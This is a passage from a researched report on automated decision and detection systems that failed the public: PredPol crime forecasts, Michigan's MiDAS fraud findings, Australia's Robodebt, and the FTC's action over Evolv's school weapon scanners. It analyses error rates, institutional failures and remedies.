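It is much less clear that the forecasts changed what police did. Police in Plainfield ignored them, and most visits in Los Angeles lasted less than a minute. In 11 departments that shared their records, arrests in areas the software flagged were as common when it had not predicted a crime there as when it had. None of the 38 departments could name an arrest that came directly from a prediction. A second paper on the Los Angeles trial, which the inspector general summarized, found no significant difference in the share of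 arrested people who belonged to minorities when police used the forecasts instead of analysts' maps. That shows only that the forecasts did not make arrests more skewed than the maps did. Research on heavy street policing has found harm, including worse school results for Black boys in parts of New York, but that policing was far more intense than a brief patrol visit.

Another worry is a feedback loop, in which patrols lead to more recorded crime in a box and the software then sends more patrols there, whatever the true level of crime. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. It would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino areas, although in surveys people of all races report using drugs at similar rates. Drug records are the most prone to this problem, because police mostly find drugs where they look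 for them. Victims usually report burglaries and stolen cars themselves, which weakens the loop but doesn't remove bias, since some groups report crime more readily than others. In Southwest Los Angeles, the share of crimes inside the algorithm's boxes fell from 4.7% to 3.9% when officers patrolled them. Feedback would have raised the share, but the fall is small enough to be chance. No one has measured a feedback loop in a force that was using PredPol.

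### Closure and after

Several forces had abandoned the software before the company closed. In April 2019 the Los Angeles police said they would end the part of their data programmes that tracked individuals and rework the part that directed patrols to high-crime areas, Courthouse News reported. A year later they dropped PredPol, citing the cost of the pandemic. Elgin had stopped using it in January 2020, and a deputy chief there called it "policing bias-by-proxy". Geolitica also moved away from forecasting. By 2022 it was offering San Ramon, a California force, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included automatic patrol suggestions, and San Ramon bought the cheapest.

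Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and was formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a SoundThinking patrol management product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime prediction code, though it had bought another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018. EFF, a digital rights group, criticized the merger and called the claim that algorithms can predict crime "blatantly false", but the robbery forecasts in Plainfield were clearly better than random.

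Lawmakers have acted against predictive policing mostly because of concerns about rights and bias. Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's earliest customers, banned predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland and New Orleans soon did the same. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It generally still allows police to buy software that predicts where crime will happen, as PredPol did.

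## Automated fraud and debt findings in Michigan and Australia

A worker earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims unemployment benefits for the other seven weeks. Employers report wages to the state only once a quarter, so the benefit agency's computer has one wage figure for all 13 weeks. Dividing it by 13 gives $600 a week.

| Weeks | Actual weekly pay | Averaged weekly pay | Claimed benefit |
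|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | $1,300 | $600 | No |
| 7–13 | $0 | $600 | Yes |

The worker truthfully reported no pay in weeks 7 to 13, but the computer shows $600 for each of those weeks, so seven honest claims look false. The quarterly total is correct, but spreading it evenly across the quarter is a mistake, because most people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a quarter lost a job partway through it.

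From 2013, Michigan mistakenly treated quarterly wages as if they were earned evenly, and from 2015 Australia did the same with annual income. Australian law assesses benefits on each fortnight's income, but the tax office mostly held yearly totals. Suppose a student receives benefits for 12 fortnights, then takes a job and earns $2,000 in each of the remaining 14. The year's pay is $28,000, which averages $1,077 a fortnight, so the student appears to have failed to report $1,077 in each of the 12 fortnights on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analysed government data and found that the share of recipients with earnings whose income was stable ranged from under 3% to about 10% across the groups he examined, according to The Conversation.

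An overpayment finding is much easier to check than a crime forecast, because payslips show what the person earned and when. Michigan did this check only after accusing tens of thousands of people. In Australia, officials had the results of a similar check before the scheme began and went ahead anyway.

### How Michigan's computer decided fraud cases

Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* traces the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state auditor general found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired several companies to build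 MiDAS, which would check eligibility and catch fraud. Sources usually give its price as $47 million, though BridgeDetroit puts it at $52 million.

The designers meant MiDAS to operate without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 it decided fraud cases with no staff involved, and it reopened claims from as far back as 2007, Government Technology reports. CSG, a contractor on the project, warned in September 2014 that old cases made up a third of the agency's workload and were harder to handle, partly because the data came from an earlier system.

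MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who later sued said that many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If a claimant did not reply within about ten days, the system treated the lack of a reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Wage records contain no evidence of intent to defraud, so the system in effect inferred intent from an unanswered form.

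Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

The agency demanded the benefits back and could add a penalty of four times that amount. If the worker in the example had received $300 a week, the agency would have demanded $2,100 in benefits and $8,400 in penalties, a total of $10,500, which is more than the worker earned in the quarter. The state collected such debts by taking money from people's pay and seizing their tax refunds. Carr reports that some people lost homes or cars, went bankrupt, or still fail credit checks.

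One man, Patterson, paid a lawyer $2,000 he had set aside for taxes. Michigan Public (2015) reported that an administrative judge cleared him because there was no evidence of fraud. Steve Gray, who ran a legal service for the unemployed, told the station he had seen a sharp rise in fraud cases at about the time the agency automated its work. He called it "robo-fraud". Gray later became the agency's director and resigned in 2020.

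The vendor maintained that MiDAS had worked as the state intended. That may be true, but it would show only that the program ran as specified.

### What the Michigan error rates measure

People usually say that 93% of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong. That figure comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, according to newspaper coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 53,633 cases were flagged over the whole period, so the agency's review covered about 42% of them.

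The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In August 2017 it announced totals for all the cases.

| Review | How the case was decided | Cases reviewed | Findings overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
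| First round, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Second round, to May 2017 | Computer and staff | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final totals, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final totals, August 2017 | Computer and staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final totals, August 2017 | All | 62,784 | about 70% |

These rates are consistent because each covers a different set of cases. The final totals include 40,195 computer-only cases, up from 22,427 in the first round. If all the first-round cases are among them, about 75% of the remaining computer-only findings were wrong. The agency also seems to have reclassified cases, since the group with staff involvement shrank from about 28,000 to 22,589. Applying the 93% rate to all 62,784 cases would give about 58,000 false findings, but the agency overturned roughly 44,000.

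Another published error rate, 92%, comes from appeals. According to Open Minds, the state auditor reported in 2016 that only 8% of appealed fraud findings stood. People who knew they had done nothing wrong were presumably more likely to appeal, so this figure probably overstates the error rate among all findings, though it is close to the rate in the first review.

In 72% of the fraud findings reversed up to May 2017, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the United States Department of Labor later disallowed. Reviewers reversed those cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of pay, and many employers were slow to cooperate, so some of the people cleared may not have been entitled to every payment. But the agency had accused them of fraud without the weekly figures it needed to tell whether they had been overpaid. It was also reviewing its own decisions,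 which gave it some reason to uphold them.

Staff involvement roughly halved the error rate, but more than four in ten findings were still wrong. A caseworker who sees $600 listed for every week, with no sign that the number is an average, has little reason to doubt the accusation.

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015 and later refunded about $21 million. In January 2024, Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. By Carr's count, the system had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, so most of them got nothing from the settlement. Claimants also sued the contractors in federal court and settled separately. The agency chose the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract.

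### A savings forecast in Australia

Australia's scheme, later known as Robodebt, started with officials whose job was to find savings. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services handled policy and law. In June 2014 a compliance branch at Human Services proposed comparing the income recipients had reported with tax office records and, where the two differed, averaging the annual tax figure across the year. Officials had averaged income before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of regular pay.

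Lawyers at Social Services advised in 2014 that a debt calculated by averaging income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Human Services officials responded in January 2015 by deleting the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from a briefing for Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March said there would be no change to how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments, but the department still planned to average income, and the law had not changed.

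Human Services also knew that averaging was inaccurate. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff worked out by hand. The department was therefore going to send people demands for sums that were almost always wrong. This does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing, because a difference can be small or in the recipient's favour.

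The Australian government budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion by 2021–22. It had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind, a net loss of A$565 million.

A pilot ran in May and June 2015, with 1,000 recipients and then another 1,600. It tested the manual process that staff would use until an online system was ready. About 60% of the people contacted did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The department would have to average their income because they had supplied no payslips. Officials drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it from going to her. The Royal Commission that later investigated thought she might have heard the results orally, or that staff were afraid to give her bad news. The full scheme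 started on 1 July 2015.

### Warnings that did not stop Robodebt

The online version went live in July 2016. It told people that their reported income did not match tax office records and asked them to explain. The debts went back as far as 2010–11, so some people had to find payslips that were five or six years old. A shift worker in youth care told a Senate committee that reporting earnings accurately was impossible even at the time, according to the committee's report, quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022).

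Criticism grew in December 2016. Human Services said that about 80% of the letters it had sent between July and December had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. These were percentages of letters and did not show whether the debts were correct. The department had calculated many of the debts by averaging, so it was using the method's output as evidence that the method worked. In a later phase of the scheme, about 48% of the people who got a letter turned out to have no debt. From 2017–18 to 2019–20, averaging contributed to between 52% and 66% of debts.

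Staff could see the problem in individual files. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 Campbell emailed staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income, and Taylor wrote to Campbell the same day. The Royal Commission found Campbell's statement false and said Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Whiteford warned publicly about averaging that year. He recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter.

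A successful appeal helped the person who brought it but did not change the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside several debts based on averaging, and on 8 March 2017 it held that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal, and so avoided a ruling from a higher court. The tribunal did not routinely publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily use them. Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against averaging, set out the legal objections in an article in April 2018.

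The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, came closest to stopping the scheme. He began an inquiry in early 2017 and asked Social Services for the scheme's legal basis. The department first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a new, contrary opinion and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the process to meet its concerns. The departments he was investigating controlled the evidence, and the Ombudsman relied heavily on an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was lawful. Ministers and officials used his report to defend the scheme.

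The departments did not act on other outside advice. Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers in February 2017, and it nearly finished a critical report. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had decided the department should not receive it. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department paid for the opinion but never had it finalized, and debts based on averaging continued for more than a year.

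Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt after she sued. The Royal Commission found that the government had tried in both cases to avoid a ruling on averaging. After an opinion on 24 September from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, the government had no arguable defence in Amato's case. On 19 November it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Eight days later the court declared Amato's debt invalid, with the government's consent.

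### Money taken and lives lost

Published totals for Robodebt vary because some cover debts raised and others cover money collected. Mortgage Business reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each.

Some people lost much more than the average. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had agreed to a payment plan when Centrelink took $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. She had just finished maternity leave, and she told reporters that she could not then afford medical care for her daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The government also removed a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts, and in 2018 it approved orders that could stop debtors from leaving the country.

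The mothers of two young men who died by suicide testified to the Royal Commission. The commission also examined a third death, which appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017, and said it was confident there had been others. Services Australia, the agency that succeeded Human Services, could not say how many, and the commission accepted that nobody could gather such figures reliably. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and a comparison of death rates would have to separate the effect of the letters from the hardship that leads people to need benefits. The testimony still supports the conclusion that the demands contributed to deaths.

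The department had known since September 2015 that one recipient had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. It had not marked his file for extra care, and its internal investigation after his death missed this failure. By July 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two deaths that families had linked to the scheme, but he did not order a full review of it. A staff member told the commission that they had listened to several suicide attempts over the phone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

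### Compensation and findings of misconduct

The government settled a class action in 2020 for a reported $1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only $112 million was compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, after evidence from the Royal Commission showed how much officials knew.

The Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, a retired chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither accurate nor lawful. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the commission lacked much direct evidence of what happened, so it relied heavily on emails and briefs. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred six people, including Morrison and Campbell, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Sixteen people were referred to the Australian Public Service Commission, according to Information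 Age. In 2024 that body found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, then began in April 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

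The NACC cleared the other four. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking an obvious question about the legal advice. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the new findings cleared him of that allegation. The two inquiries partly addressed different questions, since a minister can fail to ask what he should have without being corrupt. The government released the sealed chapter the same week and said all the investigations were over. No one has faced criminal charges over the scheme.

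### A contractor's system and a government's own claim

In Michigan, the agency bought a system from private companies and used it to decide cases automatically. The agency could blame the vendors for the software, and the vendors could say they had built what the agency ordered, so neither side had a clear duty to check whether the findings were true. A buyer in that position needs its own test, written into the contract, before it uses the system to accuse anyone.

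In Australia there was no vendor to question, because the department that proposed the method also forecast its savings, analysed its accuracy, ran the pilot and defended the results in public. The evidence needed to refute the department's claim was in its own files, so an outsider would have needed access to them or enough payslips to repeat the calculation. This lack of outside scrutiny makes a government's claim about its own system harder to verify than a seller's, because a seller usually has a customer with some reason to be sceptical.

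Michigan and Australia had similar motives. Both governments expected the systems to bring in money, and more findings looked like success. An agency that measures a fraud system by how much money it demands will count a false accusation as a gain until someone appeals.

### What 300 files would have shown

Either government could have run its program on past claims without sending letters, as hospitals did when they tested the newer Epic sepsis model silently. It could then have given 300 flagged cases, chosen at random, to experienced staff who did not know the program's results. The staff would have obtained payslips or weekly payroll records and calculated by hand what each person owed.

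If a share p of n sampled findings are wrong, the true rate in all the flagged cases probably lies within

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

If the agency had checked a random sample of 300 MiDAS findings and 279 of them, or 93%, had been wrong, the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval would have been 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 300), or about 0.029. The agency could have said that between 90% and 96% of the computer's findings were wrong. About 95 of every 100 random samples would give a range containing the true rate.

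| Wrong findings in a sample of 300 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 279 (Michigan, first round) | 93% | 90–96% |
| 210 (Michigan, all cases) | 70% | 65–75% |
| 132 (Michigan, cases with staff involvement) | 44% | 38–50% |
| 285 (Australia, debts that differ from a hand calculation) | 95% | 93–97% |

Even the best of these results would have been reason enough to stop. The sample does not need to grow with the number of cases. A random sample of 300 gives almost the same precision for Michigan's 62,784 findings as for the 860,000 income discrepancies that Australia planned to pursue. A smaller sample would also have revealed errors this common. If 47 of 50 findings were wrong, a version of the formula suited to small samples puts the error rate between 84% and 98%.

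Showing that a system is accurate takes more work. If its true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 findings would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). An agency that finds no errors in such a sample can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of all findings are wrong. In Michigan, a 1% error rate would still have meant more than 600 false accusations, so the agency would also need to give people a fair hearing.

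Missing records would make the test harder, since employers may not answer and most people in the Australian pilot did not. Leaving those cases out could bias the result, because people who cannot be reached may differ from those who can. The agency should instead report the lowest and highest possible error rates. Suppose staff could settle only 200 of the 300 files and found 186 of them wrong. The error rate would be 62% if the other 100 findings were all right and 95% if they were all wrong. Either rate would be too high to justify a launch, and the agency would also lack proof for about a third of its accusations.

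At four hours per file, the sample would have taken 1,200 hours, or about eight months of one caseworker's time, a small cost compared with the system's price of about $50 million. The agency would first have had to decide what counted as an error and how many errors it would accept. Australia's comparison counted all differences together. A better one would count separately the people who owed nothing, those who owed less than the computer calculated and those who owed more.

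The Australian department already had a sample result this bad in 2014, so sampling helps only if someone outside the department that wants the scheme can see the result and stop the scheme. Amsterdam later abandoned a welfare fraud model after a pilot. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind savings forecasts and give them to the finance department to test. It also recommended opening the rules of automated systems to independent experts. The commission asked the government only to consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

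## Evolv weapon scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through weapon scanner called Evolv Express. Unlike the fake bomb detectors, it detects many weapons. The dispute is over how many it misses, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it does better than ordinary metal detectors, which cost about a fifth as much. Schools make up about half of Evolv's business. By November 2024, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising.

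### What the scanner does and what Evolv promised

Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that Evolv's scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry as they walk through. Software compares the readings with stored "signatures" of weapons and shows the guard where on the body a suspect object is. The customer chooses the system's sensitivity.

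Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, said in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". But only metal sets off the scanner, and harmless metal objects can set it off too. According to EFF, the FTC therefore said in its complaint that the contrast between a "weapons detection" system and a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction". Many conventional detectors can detect metals without iron in them, such as aluminium and lead, but IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, found that an evaluator had recorded that Evolv's scanner could not.

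Evolv told customers that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings without anyone emptying their pockets, and cut labour costs by up to 70%. DataGuidance reports that Evolv also claimed it screened visitors ten times faster than metal detectors. For a school, the promised labour savings were worth more than any discount on the scanner. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for staff to run the scanners, so staff account for nearly four-fifths of the cost over the lease.

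### Missed knives or false alarms

Laptops and knives both contain metal, and some laptops resemble weapons more closely on the scanner than some knives do. If a school lowers the threshold for an alert, it catches more knives but also stops more students with laptops, which slows the queue.

In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife into a school in Utica, New York. The Evolv scanner reportedly missed it, and someone used it to stab a student. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. The FTC does not define that rate, but it almost certainly means that half the students walking through set off an alert for something harmless. In a school of 1,000, staff would then have had to check about 500 students every morning. If the rate instead meant that half the alerts were wrong, the scanner would have performed far better than it has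 anywhere with published figures. Utica cancelled its contract, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives. It warned that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would rise and that schools might need more staff. It also suggested conveyor belts so that guards could pass laptops around the scanner by hand, as schools already do with metal detectors. Evolv's claims about speed and labour thus depended on low sensitivity and its claims about detection on high sensitivity, so no setting could make all of them true.

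### How many alerts find a weapon

New York's police tried the scanners in 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. In 2,749 scans, the scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false alarms. If each knife came from an alert, 12 of the 130 alerts (9.2%) were for knives.

School records show a much lower figure. Cera and Koppelman obtained seven months of results from Dorchester County, Maryland, for *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*.

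| | New York subway | Dorchester County schools |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 | 145,460 |
| Alerts | 130 | 33,515 |
| Weapons found | 12 | 123 |
| Share of other scans that set off an alert | 4.3% | 23.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| Alerts for each weapon found | 11 | 272 |

The gap has two causes of about equal size. Weapons were rarer in the schools, where guards found them about one-fifth as often, and false alarms were about five times as common. Laptops and large school supplies caused many of the false alarms.

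A school might reasonably accept 272 bag checks to find one weapon, since a check is quick and a gun can kill many people. But guards who have found hundreds of laptops may expect the next alert to be another laptop. In November 2024 a scanner in a Pittsburgh school flagged a gun and the school failed to confiscate it, though Cera and Koppelman do not explain why.

Neither set of figures gives the scanner's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many weapons got through. That also weakens the best-known criticism of the subway trial. The Legal Aid Society's *Subway Scanners Found Zero Guns* calls the trial "objectively a failure", partly because the police found no guns. But if one rider in 5,000 had carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had about a 58% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. It would have been better to test the scanner by sending officers through with hidden guns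 and knives, and to run the same crowd past an ordinary metal detector.

### The test that Evolv helped to write

In 2021, evaluators carried weapons through Evolv's scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, organized the exercise, and its March 2022 report gave the scanner an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv advertised the result as validation by a "trusted, fully independent third party".

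The university later released a fuller, 52-page version to IPVM by mistake. It scored the detection of large knives 1.3 out of 3, and the scanner had missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. NBC Chicago reports the equivalent 58% detection rate, but IPVM reports 53%. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. It also depends on which knives the evaluators chose, since the scanner never detected some of them. The scanner also missed a very small pistol twice, a detection rate of 92%.

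The published report hid these results in averages. It combined eight ratings for detecting metal weapons into one score of 2.7. If the eight counted equally and the knife rating was 1.3, the other seven averaged 2.9. A knife rating of zero would then still have left an average of about 2.5. The overall score gave a working status light or an icon for a lost connection as much weight as detecting a knife. Nobody tested laptops or umbrellas. A draft warned that such items "will produce false alerts", and an Evolv vice president changed "will" to "may".

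IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents showing that Evolv paid for the NCS4 exercise, drafted the scoring criteria and went through at least 14 versions of the report. An Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the finding that "knives were not consistently detected". The public version also left out the evaluators' comment recommending full transparency to customers.

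NCS4 denies that Evolv edited the report directly. It says it used tracked changes only to collect comments, that the evaluators approved any changes to their remarks, and that it altered no individual ratings. The denial doesn't address the main problem, which is that Evolv proposed deleting findings and the public version left them out. NCS4 also says that sellers approve the criteria and that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which contradicts what Evolv told its customers.

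Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions. It argued that publishing them would give attackers a blueprint, and it offered the full report to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. A list of knives that the scanners miss would help an attacker, but Evolv could have published the overall miss rate without naming the knives, as the BBC did.

Evolv later overstated a second test. It said in a press release that Britain's National Protective Security Authority had found the scanner highly effective. The BBC learned that the authority does not do that kind of testing, and Evolv changed the wording to say that a private company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the system. Metrix NDT said that it had run tests but that it was wrong to say it had validated the system, Silicon UK reports.

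### The complaint and the order

The FTC began investigating in October 2023, according to StateScoop's *AI weapon-detection firm ‘deceptively’ advertised to schools, venues, says FTC*. On 26 November 2024 its five commissioners voted unanimously to file a complaint in federal court, along with a settlement that Evolv had already signed. The first count alleged that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed and labour costs. The second alleged that it had promoted the NCS4 report without disclosing that it had helped design the exercise, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

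The judge signed the order on 5 December. It covers claims about detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results and the use of AI. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) shows that Evolv may still make such claims if they are not misleading and it already holds "competent and reliable evidence" that they are true, although EFF wrote that the order stops Evolv from making any of them.

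Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. A school or district qualified if it had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, unless it had

- first run a pilot of at least 30 days,
- bought 15 or more scanners, or
- added more scanners over 45 days after first using them.

Presumably the FTC thought these customers had seen enough to judge for themselves. A pilot reveals false alarms, but it reveals missed knives only if someone carries test knives through the scanners. Evolv said the eligible customers brought in about 4% of its recurring revenue. Baltimore's schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract in 2024, during the investigation but too late to qualify.

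No school got its money back. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the FTC cannot obtain refunds under the provision it used against Evolv, which allows only injunctions. The commissioners also disagreed about giving schools the right to cancel. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) objected that the schools' contracts contained no such right and that the FTC had no power to rewrite them. Ferguson thought the measure was on the "very edge" of the FTC's authority but lawful, because it only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments under contracts it had won by deception.

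Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the order, and no court has tested them. Publicly, it disagreed with them and said it had done nothing wrong. It stressed that the settlement involved no payment and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. The case was about advertising, but the complaint also challenged the scanner's effectiveness by alleging that it failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings.

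### Why schools kept the scanners

Most schools that commented publicly said they would stay with Evolv. Cera and Koppelman interviewed several of them for their employer, Hunterbrook Media. A fund affiliated with Hunterbrook held Evolv shares when the article appeared, so the reporters may have looked harder for satisfied customers than for unhappy ones.

Some school districts had tested the scanners themselves. Lawrence Fernandez, the safety director in Madera, California, had police officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable" and was satisfied, though he found that small knives could get through on lighter settings. Rio Rancho in New Mexico said its staff regularly checked the scanners' accuracy. These checks are better evidence than anything Evolv published, but neither district reported how many weapons the scanners caught and missed.

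Others said that the scanners deterred students from bringing weapons. Alexandria, Virginia, reported 71% fewer weapon-related incidents during its pilot, and Prince William County reported a 72% fall in weapons other than guns. A scanner can deter students even if it misses many knives, as long as they don't know that. But both districts compared one period with another and had no similar schools without scanners as a comparison. Fewer weapons found could also mean that students were using another door. In Niagara Falls, the security director valued the scanner for showing where on the body an object was, because a metal detector "just beeps".

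Evolv has kept growing since the order. It added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, some of them in education, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

### What an order can do after the sale

The Evolv order defines competent and reliable evidence as tests or other research that qualified people have objectively conducted and evaluated, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. This standard is weaker than verification because the seller may run the tests itself and need not publish them. But the seller must have the evidence before it advertises.

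The FTC has applied similar terms to other AI companies. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias and among the most accurate available. A government laboratory regularly tests and ranks such software, but the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for its claims. The order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy, bias or ability to spot fake faces, according to Akin's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* (2024).

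Workado advertised that its tool could identify AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy, but on non-academic writing it was right only 53.2% of the time. Mufarrige (2026), who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, says in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that the 53.2% figure came from the company's own testing. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the testing as independent. If Mufarrige is right, Workado had evidence against its own claim. The company paid nothing, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088.

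Such orders mainly deter a company from repeating a specific claim, because a second offence is expensive. They do less to deter a first offence, which cost neither Evolv nor Workado any money. A company can switch to claims too vague to test. After IPVM's reporting, Evolv's slogans shifted from ending the threat of active shooters to "creating safer experiences". Orders also come too late to protect the student in Utica or the money that schools had already spent.

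In July 2025, the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review past orders and seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that a tool is not illegal merely because someone might misuse it, and said it would still pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. That reasoning does not undermine the Evolv order, which concerned the company's own claims. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, had voted for the Evolv order and against the Rytr one.

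The FTC's later cases fit that distinction. In August 2026 it finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an "Active Listening" service (FTC, 2026). According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the firms said the service used AI to target advertisements based on people's conversations, but it only resold email lists. Air AI, which sold software meant to replace customer service staff, agreed to an $18 million judgment. The buyers in these cases were businesses, not public bodies such as schools.

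In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. Under it, a company that misrepresented how often its system was wrong could be liable for deception, though a wrong answer would not by itself break the law.

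## AI note-takers for doctors in Ontario

Ontario tested its AI note-takers before approving them, unlike most of the buyers in the earlier cases. All 20 products it approved had made mistakes in the test.

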